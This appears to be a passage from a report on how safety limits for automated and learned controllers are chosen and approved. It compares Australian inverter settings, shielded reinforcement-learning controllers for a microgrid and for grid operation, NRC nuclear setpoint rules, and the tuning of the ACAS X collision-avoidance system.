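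The figure covers the first full quarter after the rule took effect, when many installers were probably still following their old practices, so it shouldn't be applied to today's installations. But the problem wasn't new. AEMO's *AS/NZS 4777.2* estimates that up to 40 percent of rooftop solar inverters installed since 2016 may lack some settings required by the previous edition or the local network's connection agreement. The two percentages cover different inverters and different rules, so they don't show that compliance got worse.

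The wrong settings affected how inverters behaved during faults. About half of the inverters that followed earlier standards failed to stay connected, while those with the 2020 settings generally did. An inverter that disconnects during a fault adds a loss of generation to the original problem.

These results come from installed equipment, which certification laboratories do not test. AEMO has an ongoing program to investigate how inverters behave after installation. Its *Compliance of Distributed Energy Resources with Technical Settings* (April 2023) reported on solar inverters, and a December update described what various parties had done since.

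An installer typically selects a set of regional settings when first switching the inverter on. If the installer picks an old set, the panels still produce electricity and the customer's bill still goes down, so neither the installer nor the customer has any reason to notice. That probably explains part of the problem, but AEMO was hoping to learn more about the causes from inspections. The inspection program for small solar systems now checks the settings, which also lets inspectors catch individual mistakes.

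In a submission to the Australian government, AEMO describes persistent gaps in compliance and suggests monitoring devices throughout their lives instead of relying on approval before sale. It also calls for accreditation of installers and a unified register of data. No manufacturer needed to cheat, as the makers of some diesel cars did on laboratory emissions tests, because an inverter could pass its test legitimately and then be installed with the wrong settings.

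Germany's inverters followed a flawed rule exactly. Australia's rule was an improvement, but many inverters were not set to follow it. Whoever chooses the limits for a learned controller could face either problem. Reading the installed value back from the device and comparing it with the approved one would catch the Australian kind of error with little effort. This check would not have helped in Germany, because every reading would have matched the approved 50.2 Hz.

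### A learned controller for a village

The inverters described so far follow fixed rules. *Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids* (Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues, 2026) describes a reinforcement learning controller for the power supply of a village with no connection to the main grid. The village has a wind turbine, a battery and two diesel-type generators. Every minute, the controller chooses whether to start or stop a generator and how fast to charge or discharge the battery. Its reward falls as the generators burn fuel and as the battery wears out.

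The work took place in a simulator, using a year of real demand and wind data from remote microgrids. A set of safety filters, which Nekoei and colleagues call shields, enforced the limits:

| What is limited | Number | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Battery charge | 10 to 90 percent, or down to 5 in an emergency | Protection of the battery |
| Power of a running generator | 120 to 400 kW, or up to 440 in an emergency | Protection of the generator |
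| Shortest run of a generator | 30 minutes | Protection of the generator |
| Average generator power over 48 hours of operation | 70 percent of rated power | ISO 8528-1, an international standard |
| Starting order | Second generator only after the first | Compatibility with existing control systems |
| Supply minus demand | Zero at all times | The village's need for power |

Some of these limits interact. The village uses 320 kW on average, which is more than 70% of a generator's rated 400 kW (280 kW). In a long calm, one generator therefore can't supply the village alone without breaking the 48-hour limit, even though 320 kW is well below its maximum. The shield has to account for this before it lets the controller switch the other generator off.

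Most of the shields cut a command back to the permitted value. Keeping supply equal to demand is harder, because a generator that has just begun to shut down may need up to eight minutes before it can deliver power again. The shield for this constraint therefore simulates the next nine minutes before it accepts a command. It assumes that demand rises and wind falls at the fastest rates on record, that the battery discharges at full power, and that the generators start as soon as they can. If the village would run short of power, the shield replaces the command with the closest safe one. It also runs a milder scenario, with steady wind and demand but without the emergency reserves, so that the controller doesn't come to depend on them.

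The learned controller used 24 percent less fuel than a rule-based policy that utilities currently use, with about the same battery wear. The comparison averaged ten training runs over 100 test days, and the researchers found no violations of any limit. Part of the saving probably comes from the learned controller switching both generators off. The rule-based policy always keeps one running, which burns at least 40 liters an hour (a fixed 10 liters, plus 0.25 liters per kW at the minimum output of 120 kW).

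That running generator is also a backup, and the simulation doesn't fully measure its value. The shield's worst case covers demand, wind and the controller's own battery commands, but not a battery failure. The shield's model of the equipment was also exactly right at every step, which Nekoei and colleagues consider realistic because microgrids have precise sensors. The test days excluded December and January and came from the same year as the training data, so the controller may have trained on some of them. The 24 percent saving is a good reason to try the controller on a real microgrid, but a utility shouldn't count on saving that much.

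A controller that acted at random also obeyed every limit, because the shields corrected it, but it performed badly. A version trained with the multiplier method avoided violations but burned more fuel than the shielded version. Penalizing the shielded controller each time a shield stepped in made it too cautious, and it left the generators running longer.

Most of the thresholds came from equipment protection or an international standard, so the learning algorithm didn't choose them. Three of the five researchers work at the research institute of Hydro-Québec, a utility, which may be why the list is so practical. The utility would also choose the weight that trades fuel against battery life. The worst case in the nine-minute simulation is also a threshold, taken from historical records. If a storm makes the wind drop faster than those records show, the guarantee no longer holds, even if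 the limits haven't changed.

### Overloads behind a safety filter

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tried a similar idea on transmission grids, again only in a simulator. The limit is on line loading, the current on a line divided by the most it can carry without overheating. Before each action, a safety filter simulates one step ahead. If any line would exceed the limit, the filter blocks the action and the controller does nothing for that step.

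In the hardest test, the simulator knocked out a power line and recorded how long the grid survived, up to 200 steps. These are averages over 20 runs:

| Controller | Steps survived | Highest line loading | Actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Learned policy with filter | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with filter | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The third controller, which chooses a broad goal and then passes it to a layer that checks whether it is safe, did well. The second had a filter that was supposed to keep every line below its limit, yet the worst line averaged 14 percent over. This contradicts Malik's description of the filter as a guarantee that holds however poor the policy is. The filter probably failed because it can only refuse actions. When a line fails, its current moves to neighboring lines and may overload them immediately. Doing nothing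 then leaves the overload in place, and the filter cannot propose a better action.

On a larger grid the controllers had never trained on, every version survived all 200 steps. The filter lowered the two-level policy's highest loading from 0.98 to 0.87, but the simple learned policy peaked at only 0.88 without a filter. The paper also seems unfinished, since it still contains an instruction to replace two placeholder figures, so its results need more caution than the microgrid study's.

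Malik gives the filter's limit as 1.0 in the main text and 0.98 in the appendix. On a line rated at 1,000 amps, the difference is 20 amps of safety margin, which the developer chose. The rating matters far more, and in these tests it came with the simulator. On a real grid, the line's owner would normally set the rating, so a filter limit of 1.0 would allow as much current as the owner had decided the line could carry.

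## Nuclear reactors: limits proposed by the operator and approved by the regulator

The operator of an American nuclear reactor calculates its own limits, as the owner of a power line does. Unlike that owner, the operator can't use them until the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), has approved them as part of the license. Some limits change with every load of fuel, and approving each new value took so much effort that in 1988 the NRC offered to approve the calculation method instead. This is probably the closest precedent for a periodically retrained controller, though it fits less well than it first appears to.

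### Limits in the license

The basic rule, section 50.36 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, dates from 1968, and its current text is in eCFR's *Technical specifications*. Anyone who applies to run a reactor must propose technical specifications, derive them from the plant's safety analysis, and summarize the reasons for them. The NRC may add more. According to NRC guidance, the approved specifications are attached to the operating license. If the safety analysis assumes that the coolant pressure never exceeds 1,325 psi, for example, the specification will be 1,325 psi. The operator normally has to apply for a license amendment to change it.

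Four kinds of specification matter most here:

| Kind | What it covers | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | A variable, such as pressure, that protects a barrier against the release of radioactivity | If the reactor exceeds it, shut down, notify the NRC, and restart only with its permission |
| Safety system setting | The reading at which automatic protection acts | Choose it so that the protection acts before the reactor exceeds a safety limit |
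| Operating condition | The lowest performance of equipment that safe operation requires | If the plant doesn't meet it, shut down or take a permitted remedy |
| Surveillance requirement | Tests, calibrations and inspections | Carry them out, to show that the plant stays within the other limits |

(Two other categories cover design features and management procedures.)

The operator must set an operating condition for any variable whose starting value the accident analysis assumes, because the analysis doesn't apply if the reactor was running under different conditions when the accident began. It must also set one for equipment that operating experience or a risk assessment has shown to be important to public safety. The developers of the cooling controller BCOOLER had no comparable way to find a missing limit.

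Part 53, a newer set of rules, keeps technical specifications but describes them differently. According to the eCFR, they must include limits on the amount of radioactive material in the reactor system that could escape in an accident.

Safety limits apply at every moment, and the industry once tried to change that. *The Race to Resolve the Boiling Water Reactor Safety Limit Problem*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticizes the industry, describes a fault in which a pressure regulator sticks open. In some reactors, this could briefly violate one safety limit. The violation wouldn't necessarily damage the fuel, but operators could then no longer rely on a second limit, which protects the fuel from overheating. In July 2006 the industry asked the NRC to allow momentary violations by revising only the explanatory text, which isn't formally part of the specifications.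 The NRC refused this change, which would have weakened the limit without changing its numerical value.

Operating conditions allow more time for correction. If a reactor falls short of the required margin against overheating, the operator has two hours to restore the margin and, if that fails, another four to bring power below 25 percent.

### From an accident analysis to a trip setting

The safety analysis assumes that the reactor will trip, or shut down automatically, by a certain point, called the analytical limit. Instruments are never perfectly accurate, so the operator has to set the trip below that limit.

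The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (Regulatory Guide 1.105, 2021) describes an acceptable way to calculate that distance. It endorses the International Society of Automation's *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2018), a standard the society reaffirmed in 2025. The guide isn't binding, and an operator may use another method if it can justify that method to the NRC.

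Suppose the analysis assumes a trip before the reactor passes 118 percent of its rated power. The figures that follow are invented, but the method is the usual one. The instrument has three sources of error:

- an error of up to 4 points in either direction, from conditions in the reactor during the accident
- an error of up to 3 points in either direction, from drift since the last calibration
- a bias of 1 point, which always makes the reading too low

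The first two are random and independent, so they will rarely both be at their worst in the same direction. Engineers therefore combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares. The bias never cancels out, so they add it in full:

$$U = \sqrt{4^2 + 3^2} + 1 = 6$$

The highest permissible setting, the limiting trip setpoint, is 118 − 6, or 112 percent. The operator then chooses the setting it will use, the nominal trip setpoint, which NRC definitions require to be at least as conservative. Suppose it picks 109 percent. A lower setting gives more protection but makes a harmless disturbance more likely to shut the reactor down.

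The size of the random errors has to come from somewhere, and until 2018 the ISA standard gave no criterion for how cautious the estimate should be. It now asks for a band that contains the error with 95 percent probability at 95 percent confidence. The first figure is the share of errors that the band must contain. The second is how sure the operator must be, given limited data, that the band really contains that share. With few data the band has to be wider. If errors follow a bell curve and the calibration records show a standard deviation of 1.2 points for drift, the example works out like this:

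| Calibration results available | Standard deviations needed | Allowance for drift | Highest trip setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.38 | 4.1 points | 111.3% |
| 30 | 2.55 | 3.1 points | 112.0% |
| 100 | 2.23 | 2.7 points | 112.2% |
| Unlimited | 1.96 | 2.4 points | 112.4% |

An operator without enough data for any such calculation must use a bounding estimate and document the basis for it.

BCOOLER's developers left a margin of one standard deviation below the manager's temperature limit. A chiller doesn't need margins as large as a reactor's, but the number of standard deviations in a reactor's margin follows from a stated standard that the regulator has reviewed, and BCOOLER's margin wasn't based on such a standard.

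Even the nuclear method leaves room for argument. For example, an instrument's maker may say that it can drift by 0.25 percent of its range every six months, while the plant calibrates it every 24 months. Adding the drift for the four periods gives 1 percent, while combining the four as independent errors gives 0.5 percent. Which figure is right depends on whether the instrument keeps drifting in the same direction or wanders back and forth. NRC staff and the industry discussed for years how to handle this. The standard now notes that the cautious estimate of total error depends on its purpose. A large estimate is cautious when the operator is choosing the trip setting, but a small one is cautious when the operator is judging a test, because a generous tolerance can hide an instrument that is starting to fail.

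### What the periodic tests look for

The trip setting drifts between calibrations. At each periodic test, technicians record the setting they find before correcting it. Traditionally, they compared this "as-found" setting with an allowable value in the technical specifications. NRC (2004) defines the allowable value as the least conservative as-found setting at which the instrument still counts as operable.

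In the example, a bench test can reveal the drift but not the 4-point error or the 1-point bias, which appear only in an accident. The allowable value has to leave room for both, so one reasonable choice is 118 − 4 − 1, or 113 percent. If technicians find the trip at 112.5 percent, it would still have protected the reactor, and under the traditional rule they only have to reset it.

The NRC has since moved to a stricter comparison, with a band on both sides of the setting where technicians last left the instrument. If the expected drift is 3 points, the band around 109 runs from 106 to 112:

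| As-found setting | Allowable value of 113% | Band from 106 to 112% |
|---|---|---|
| 105% | Passes | Outside, so engineers must evaluate the instrument |
| 110% | Passes | Inside |
| 112.5% | Passes | Outside, so engineers must evaluate the instrument |
| 114% | Fails | Outside, so engineers must evaluate the instrument |

The first row shows the advantage of the band. A trip at 105 percent is safer than the operator intended, but an instrument that has drifted 4 points when it should drift no more than 3 may be faulty, and it could drift upward next time. A similar test would suit a learned controller. If it suddenly stays much further from its limits than usual, it hasn't violated any of them, but the controller or its sensors have probably changed.

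The NRC's approval didn't ensure that the numbers were sound. According to the preface to the ISA standard, settings drifted out of compliance most often because operators had left too little margin. Some had set the trip exactly at the limit in the specifications. NRC staff add that many older plants' allowable values weren't based on a consistent analysis of instrument errors. When operators set up formal programs to fix this, they found that the settings in their calibration procedures conflicted with their own engineers' calculations. Australia's inverters had a similar problem, with one value in the rule and another in the equipment, but nuclear operators test their instruments regularly and so have more chances to notice a mismatch.

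### Approving a method instead of a number

When a reactor gets new fuel, its core behaves slightly differently, so some limits have to change, such as how far the operator may insert the control rods at each power level. Operators used to need a license amendment every fuel cycle to update these limits. The NRC's review of these amendments had become mostly a check that the operator had used an approved method and that the results fit the safety analysis.

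NRC's *Removal of Cycle-Specific Parameter Limits from Technical Specifications* (1988), or Generic Letter 88-16, called this an unnecessary burden on both sides. It offered all operators an alternative that the NRC had first approved for the Oconee plant:

1. The license still requires the operator to keep each variable within its limit, but refers to a separate core operating limits report for the number.
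2. The license names the approved calculation methods, by title, number and date.
3. Before each fuel cycle the operator calculates the limits by those methods. The results must respect all the limits of the safety analysis, such as those on fuel temperature.
4. The operator sends the report to the NRC as soon as it issues it, along with any changes during the cycle.

The NRC receives the report for information and can track how the numbers change over the years, but the operator doesn't wait for a reply. Trip settings can be handled similarly if the operator asks the NRC to approve a setpoint control program. Once the program is approved, the operator can revise the settings by an approved method without an amendment. Under NRC guidance, the operator also sends the NRC any revisions to the program when it issues them.

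All of this assumes that a good method produces a good number, which the NRC had reason to doubt from its own experience. NRC's *Licensee Qualification for Performing Safety Analyses* (1999) reports that errors in safety analyses are more likely to come from the person using the computer code than from the code itself. In the mid-1990s the NRC proposed letting operators use approved codes without first submitting a detailed report to prove their competence. It then emerged that the Maine Yankee plant had applied approved methods improperly. According to NRC's *Issue 183*, the staff concluded at that stage that less oversight wasn't justified. They were also worried about cores that mixed different fuel designs, which are harder to analyze.

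After reviewing the lessons of Maine Yankee, the NRC decided that its proposed guidelines already covered the problem, and it issued them in 1999. An operator can now qualify by telling the NRC, at least three months before its first application, that it has:

- procedures that stop its staff from using a method outside its approved range
- training, from the method's developer or somebody already qualified
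- comparisons of its own results with suitable data, such as measurements from the reactor's startup tests
- a quality program that evaluates the developer's updates and reports any errors back to the developer

The documents must be available for the NRC to audit. A new or changed method doesn't qualify and needs its own review.

The supplier of the reactor or fuel, whose role is roughly that of an RL controller's developer, used to do much of this work under contract. The NRC prefers operators to do it themselves because they understand their plants better as a result. Facility managers who had to write down BCOOLER's limits probably also learned something about their buildings, though nobody measured this.

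### What a retrained controller would need

A similar scheme for a learned controller would let the developer or operator install a retrained policy without fresh approval, provided it followed an approved procedure. (The EU AI Act has a related provision for changes that a provider plans in advance.) The nuclear rules suggest what the procedure would have to contain:

| Reactor core limits | Retrained controller |
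|---|---|
| Calculation method, named by title and date | Training algorithm, reward, data rules and simulator, each with a version number |
| Safety analysis limits that every result must respect | Limits and independent trips that retraining can't change |
| Comparison with startup tests | Comparison of the simulator with the equipment, and of the new policy with the old one |
| A report for each fuel cycle | A report for each release, identifying the policy installed |
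| New approval if the method changes | New approval if the reward, algorithm or equipment changes |

Filling in the right-hand column alone would improve on most current practice. But approving the method is less useful for a controller's policy than for a reactor core limit.

Engineers use physics codes to calculate a reactor's core limits, and they can check the codes' predictions against measurements from the reactor. A reinforcement learning policy has no correct value to compare with a measurement. Engineers can test whether it behaves well in certain situations, but two policies that pass every test may still act quite differently in a situation nobody tested.

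The physics codes also produce the same answer from the same inputs, and engineers have compared them with data from many reactors. Once the inputs are fixed, the method largely determines the limit. Training a controller usually involves chance, both in the policy's starting point and in the actions it tries, so two runs of the same approved procedure can produce different policies. Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable, but the resulting policy may still be atypical, so somebody has to examine each trained policy even when the procedure has been approved.

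This kind of scheme is also hard to apply to a controller that retrains often. Nuclear operators usually refuel every year or two, which gives the regulator time to read a report, but BCOOLER retrained every day. A regulator would learn very little from daily reports without software to read them, and the developer couldn't give three months' notice of each change. To use the scheme, a developer would have to freeze the policy between releases. Each release would also start a new operating record, with the same statistical limits as any short record, such as the one from the Yokkaichi chemical plant.

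The scheme suits thresholds, such as BCOOLER's safety margin, better than it suits the policy. The developers could have compared predicted peak temperatures with measured ones for several weeks and chosen a margin that covered 95 percent of the errors with 95 percent confidence. The facility manager could then have approved that method once, and the developers could have used it to update the margin as the networks changed.

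BCOOLER searches for the permitted action with the lowest predicted energy use. This search tends to select actions whose temperature the networks have underestimated, because those actions appear to save energy while staying within the temperature limits. The prediction errors on the chosen actions are therefore the ones that matter, and they are probably worse than the average error. A reactor's pressure gauge doesn't have this problem, because nobody chooses the reactor's pressure based on where the gauge's error is most favorable.

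### Licensing gates set by researchers

Ibrahim and Lim (2025), in *A Deterministic Assurance Framework for Licensable Explainable AI Grid-Interactive Nuclear Control*, propose a way to produce evidence about a learned controller that a nuclear regulator could audit. They claim that such controllers can't be licensed under current rules, and that the NRC and others see verification and trustworthiness as the main obstacles. The first claim is not an NRC ruling, and Section 50.36 doesn't mention learned controllers.

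Their method is to declare pass-or-fail thresholds, which they call licensing gates, before testing. They then run each controller once through eight fixed disturbances in a simulated 600-megawatt plant. The controller moves the valve that admits steam to the turbine. They compared a reinforcement learning controller with two conventional ones that an optimization program had tuned. A controller had to pass every gate:

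| Gate | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Time in an unsafe state | Zero. Unsafe means fuel above 1,500°C, a turbine more than 10 percent too fast, or grid frequency below 49 Hz |
| Score for following demand | At least 0.90, which allows an average error of about 2.5 megawatts |
| Severity of disturbances | At most 1.00 on a weighted index |
| Turbine speed overshoot | At most 5 percent |
| Average overall score | At least 0.90 |
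| Randomness of the learned policy | Within a fixed range |

Ibrahim and Lim report that the learned controller passed all the gates, while the conventional controllers failed some in the most severe disturbances. The learned controller also moved the valve less.

Declaring the gates in advance is a strength because nobody can then loosen a threshold after seeing the results. Fixed tests also make the evidence easy to audit, since anyone with the same software should get the same result. But a single run can't show whether the controller would have failed a slightly different test. For example, the standard increase in demand was 4 percent of the plant's output, and a controller that passed that test might still fail at 5 percent.

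A supplementary check in the same paper also weakens the result. Across three random seeds, the learned controller's average score was about 0.95 at full power but only 0.78 at 80 percent power, below the required 0.90. Ibrahim and Lim exclude this check from their licensing conclusions, yet they write in their summary that the controller passed all the gates at both power levels. They also describe the check's pass-or-fail outcomes as uniform across the three controllers, which is hard to reconcile with the conventional ones failing in the main test.

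Some of the gates were very easy to pass. The simulated grid runs at 60 Hz, so the 49 Hz gate is 11 Hz below normal. In the supplementary check, every controller's median lowest frequency was about 59 Hz. For comparison, one American plant has a trip setting of 57.5 Hz for its coolant pumps.

Good and bad controllers get the same result on the fuel temperature gate. To isolate the controller's behavior, Ibrahim and Lim set the normal effects of temperature on reactor power to zero. In their published equations, moving the steam valve therefore does not change the reactor's heat output or fuel temperature. The study is in effect a test of turbine control. Ibrahim and Lim plan to restore the temperature effects in later work.

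The researchers who built the learned controller also chose the disturbances, the gates and the weights in the overall score. They say that the thresholds reflect expectations about safety and grid support, but don't derive them from an accident analysis, as an applicant under section 50.36 would have to. The operator in the earlier example established the 118 percent before picking a trip setting. A regulator could still adopt the format and supply its own gates and disturbances, preferably without showing the developer all of the disturbances beforehand.

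### Automatic control at a working reactor

*Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, September 2026) reported that engineers at Purdue University had adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, the first experiment of its kind in the United States. Automatic control doesn't have to involve learning, so the test isn't evidence that a learned policy can run a reactor.

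A larger effort may produce such evidence. *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026) describes a partnership between Microsoft and the US Department of Energy that uses AI to automate reactor control and reduce licensing paperwork at national laboratories. The department generally authorizes its own reactors, so the limits there wouldn't necessarily need NRC approval. Using AI for the paperwork may matter as much as using it for control, because a plant's limits come from its safety analysis. If AI helps write that analysis, someone will have to check its use of approved methods as carefully as the NRC learned to check people's.

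## Aircraft collision avoidance: limits agreed in a joint committee

A nuclear operator can work out limits for its own reactor, but two airliners on a collision course may belong to different companies and carry equipment from different makers. If both follow advice to climb, they may still collide. Regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots therefore agree on shared decision rules in joint committees.

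The latest product of those committees is ACAS X, a family of systems that advise pilots to climb, descend or level off in the last minute or so before a possible collision. It succeeds TCAS, which the United States has required on large airliners since the early 1990s. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization, lists the current version of TCAS and the airliner versions of ACAS X as the only such systems mandated in Europe. Pilots must follow the systems' advice even when an air traffic controller has told them to do something else.

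### Planning in a model

ACAS X's developers wrote down a Markov decision process describing how two aircraft might move, and a computer calculated the best advice for every situation in it. This is planning, because the probabilities are known before the calculation starts, whereas a reinforcement learning controller has to discover the results of its actions by trying them. In both cases, people first decide how bad each outcome is and the policy follows from those numbers, so both raise the same question of who should choose them.

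Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, a review partly by the system's designers, describe the parts of the model. In the version that gives vertical advice they are:

- **States:** the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous advice, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally.
- **Actions:** 16 kinds of advice, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" or "do not descend", plus no advice.
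- **Probabilities:** random accelerations by the other aircraft and random delays before the pilot responds.
- **Costs:** a large one for a near collision, and smaller ones for giving advice, strengthening it or reversing it.

The calculation, called dynamic programming, starts at the moment when the aircraft meet and works backward. For each state s and action a it computes

$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

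where c is the immediate cost and P the probability that state s′ comes next. In words, the expected cost of an action is its own cost plus the average cost of what may follow, assuming the best choice each time. The results go into a lookup table, which the manufacturer installs on the aircraft.

In flight, the sensors can't measure the exact state, so the system averages the table's costs over several possible states and picks the action with the lowest average. It also adds some costs during the flight. For example, when the other aircraft is already set to climb, a large added cost rules out climbing too.

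Researchers have also trained collision avoidance policies with deep reinforcement learning, though Katz and colleagues say such methods are often brittle. *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022) is, as its title suggests, about tuning the reward, so someone still has to choose the numbers.

### The price of an alert

A developer of ACAS X told the Flight Safety Foundation that a perfectly safe system could alert pilots all the time. Nobody would fly with such a system for long. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling* (Smith, 2013) reports that TCAS alerts so often during approaches to parallel runways that pilots often switch off its climb and descend advice. The planning model leaves out this loss of trust, so the penalty for an alert has to reflect it.

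The field measures safety by near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Fewer than one in ten of these is an actual collision. The risk ratio is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it, so lower is better.

Suppose a near collision costs 1 and an alert costs c. If an alert would reduce the probability of a near collision from p to q, alerting is the cheaper choice when q + c is less than p. The system therefore stays silent unless the alert reduces the risk by more than c, which makes c a threshold. Take three invented groups of encounters:

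| Encounter | Number | Risk without alert | Risk with alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a collision course | 100 | 30% | 1% |
| Likely to pass close | 1,000 | 2% | 0.1% |
| Likely to pass 500 feet apart | 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |

With no system there would be 30 + 20 + 5, or 55, near collisions. The cost of an alert decides how many remain:

| Cost of an alert | Alerts | Near collisions | Risk ratio |
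|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 11,100 | 3 | 5% |
| 0.001 | 1,100 | 7 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 26 | 47% |

Raising the cost from 0.0001 to 0.001 removes 10,000 alerts and adds four near collisions. Whoever makes that change accepts one more near collision for every 2,500 alerts avoided, perhaps without ever putting it that way. (The real system can also wait a second and decide again, which makes the trade less harsh.)

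*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how a team at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tuned the system's actual costs in nine rounds over 15 months. The first version reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter, it switched between advising up and down ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the cost of a reversal and gave any further reversal an infinite cost, which is a strict limit because no benefit elsewhere can outweigh it.

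Early versions also told pilots to climb or descend more often than TCAS did. The team raised the penalty for every alert and added another that grew with the difference between the advised and current vertical speeds. By the last round, these disruptive alerts were 28 percent less frequent than with TCAS. Safety did not suffer, because the new method was enough of an improvement over the old rules to both increase safety and reduce alerts. Once a policy is optimal for its model, however, reducing alerts increases risk.

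### Results against TCAS

The American tuning team and EUROCONTROL both compared ACAS X with TCAS by running the same simulated encounters through each. The European results come from EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022):

| | US prototype, 2013 | Later version in Europe, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio of TCAS | 3.60% | about 4.9% |
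| Risk ratio of ACAS X | 1.48% | 3.7 to 4.2% |
| Reduction in risk | 59% | 16 to 24% |
| Reduction in alerts | 59% | about 60% |

(Holland and colleagues also give the reduction in alerts as 50 percent in one place.) By the American figures, out of 1,000 encounters that would have been near collisions, TCAS would leave the equivalent of 36 and ACAS X about 15. ACAS X itself would cause roughly eight of those 15, in encounters that would otherwise have ended safely.

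The gain in safety was much smaller in Europe, where the traffic, the simulation and the software version were different. The risk ratio also depends heavily on which aircraft carry the equipment. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS makes a near collision about 8 times less likely if one aircraft has it (a risk ratio of 12.5 percent), and about 62 times less likely if both have it and their pilots follow the advice (1.6 percent). A rule that requires a risk ratio below 5 percent therefore needs to specify the encounters, the equipment and how pilots respond.

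A risk ratio also covers only the simulated encounters. In January 2025, a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided at low altitude over Washington, DC. TCAS performed as intended, according to Katz and colleagues, but it doesn't advise pilots to climb or descend so close to the ground. EUROCONTROL's simulated encounters began at 1,000 feet.

### Who chose the numbers

Congress required the equipment after a collision in 1986 that killed 79 people, according to Aerospace America, but it left the detailed numbers to others. For ACAS X, several organizations shared the work:

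| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Risk ratio as the measure of safety | Accepted internationally through ICAO, the UN's aviation agency |
| Costs of alerts, reversals and near collisions | Lincoln Laboratory's tuning team, working for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
| Target during tuning: at least as good as TCAS on every measure | The FAA's development program |
| European targets, such as at least 5% less risk and 5% fewer alerts | SESAR, Europe's air traffic research program |
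| The finished standard | Committees of RTCA in the US and EUROCAE in Europe, by consensus |
| Legal approval | The FAA, and the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) |

The FAA's TCAS office paid for the ACAS X program. The *Concept of Operations for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* lists contributors from the FAA, Lincoln Laboratory, and contractors such as Regulus and Aurora Sciences. The design team regularly presented its results to the RTCA and EUROCAE committees, whose members include regulators, equipment and aircraft makers, airlines, and unions of pilots and air traffic controllers. RTCA accepted ACAS X on September 20, 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* set November 3, 2022 as the start date for its international provisions.

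The committees judged ACAS X by its results, but the standard they published includes the decision logic as computer code. An equipment maker gets a finished table and can't change the penalty for a reversal. So the designers had to meet a performance standard, while the makers largely have to follow a prescriptive rule. This is sensible because the right advice for one aircraft depends on what the other will do, much as the right cutoff for a German solar inverter depended on all the other inverters.

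Some of the acceptance figures were flexible. One of the measures SESAR said ACAS X absolutely had to satisfy was giving corrective advice in "nearly all" very close encounters, with 95 percent as the guidance value. TCAS managed 97 percent and ACAS X only 85. EUROCONTROL nevertheless recommended accepting this result. The missed encounters all involved aircraft converging very slowly, the safety simulations found no harm, and reducing alerts was one of the aims. SESAR had also meant its criteria to guide development, not as conditions for deployment.

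EUROCONTROL was probably right, since the 95 percent figure was a stand-in for safety and the more direct measure had improved. But it decided how much the figure mattered only after seeing the result. It instead applied a broader test that required no deterioration on average and no serious deterioration in any area. Such a test needs expert judgment, and a developer judging its own controller could easily abuse it.

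### For and against committee decisions

A committee can combine knowledge that no single member has. Holland and colleagues found that about half of American TCAS alerts came from aircraft passing 500 feet apart vertically while pilots kept watch by eye, a procedure that is rare elsewhere. In Europe, the main nuisance alerts were for aircraft leveling off 1,000 feet above or below another. A system tuned only for American traffic might have left Europe's main problem unsolved. Pilots also knew from experience that reversals cause confusion, which isn't obvious from a collision probability.

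The committees also let the people affected by a tradeoff help choose it. BCOOLER's developers found that facility managers couldn't assign a weight to breaking a temperature limit. Katz and colleagues suggest preference elicitation, which infers such weights from people's preferences between possible results. They name the FAA, SESAR, potential vendors and pilots' associations as the parties whose preferences matter, but not passengers.

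The main worry is that the companies that will sell the equipment, and the airlines that will buy it, help write the rule they must follow. The published record doesn't show that they weakened ACAS X, and both groups have strong reasons to prevent collisions. But consensus gives each of them some power to delay or soften a requirement. Reaching consensus is also slow. A small set of changes to TCAS took nearly six years to develop and validate, and ACAS X took nine years from the start of formal research to RTCA's acceptance.

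Limited access makes influence harder to detect. RTCA sells its standards, so anyone who wanted to check the logic, as Mats Järlström checked the formula for yellow lights, would first have to buy the standard. Confidentiality agreements protect the radar data behind the European tests. But many of the American encounter models are public, as is EUROCONTROL's report with its unfavorable results. EUROCONTROL also provided a real check on the American designers by using its own simulator and writing its own versions of the ACAS X software.

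### Simulated encounters and flight tests

Near collisions are too rare to study in real traffic alone, so testers build an encounter model, which generates artificial encounters with the same statistical patterns as real ones. EUROCONTROL started with 12 million flight hours of radar data and selected 22,876 encounters in which aircraft had passed within half a nautical mile of each other horizontally. It was largely luck that these aircraft didn't pass even closer, so the model kept their speeds and turns but reduced the horizontal gap to less than 500 feet. The main safety tests used nine million artificial encounters, equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours.

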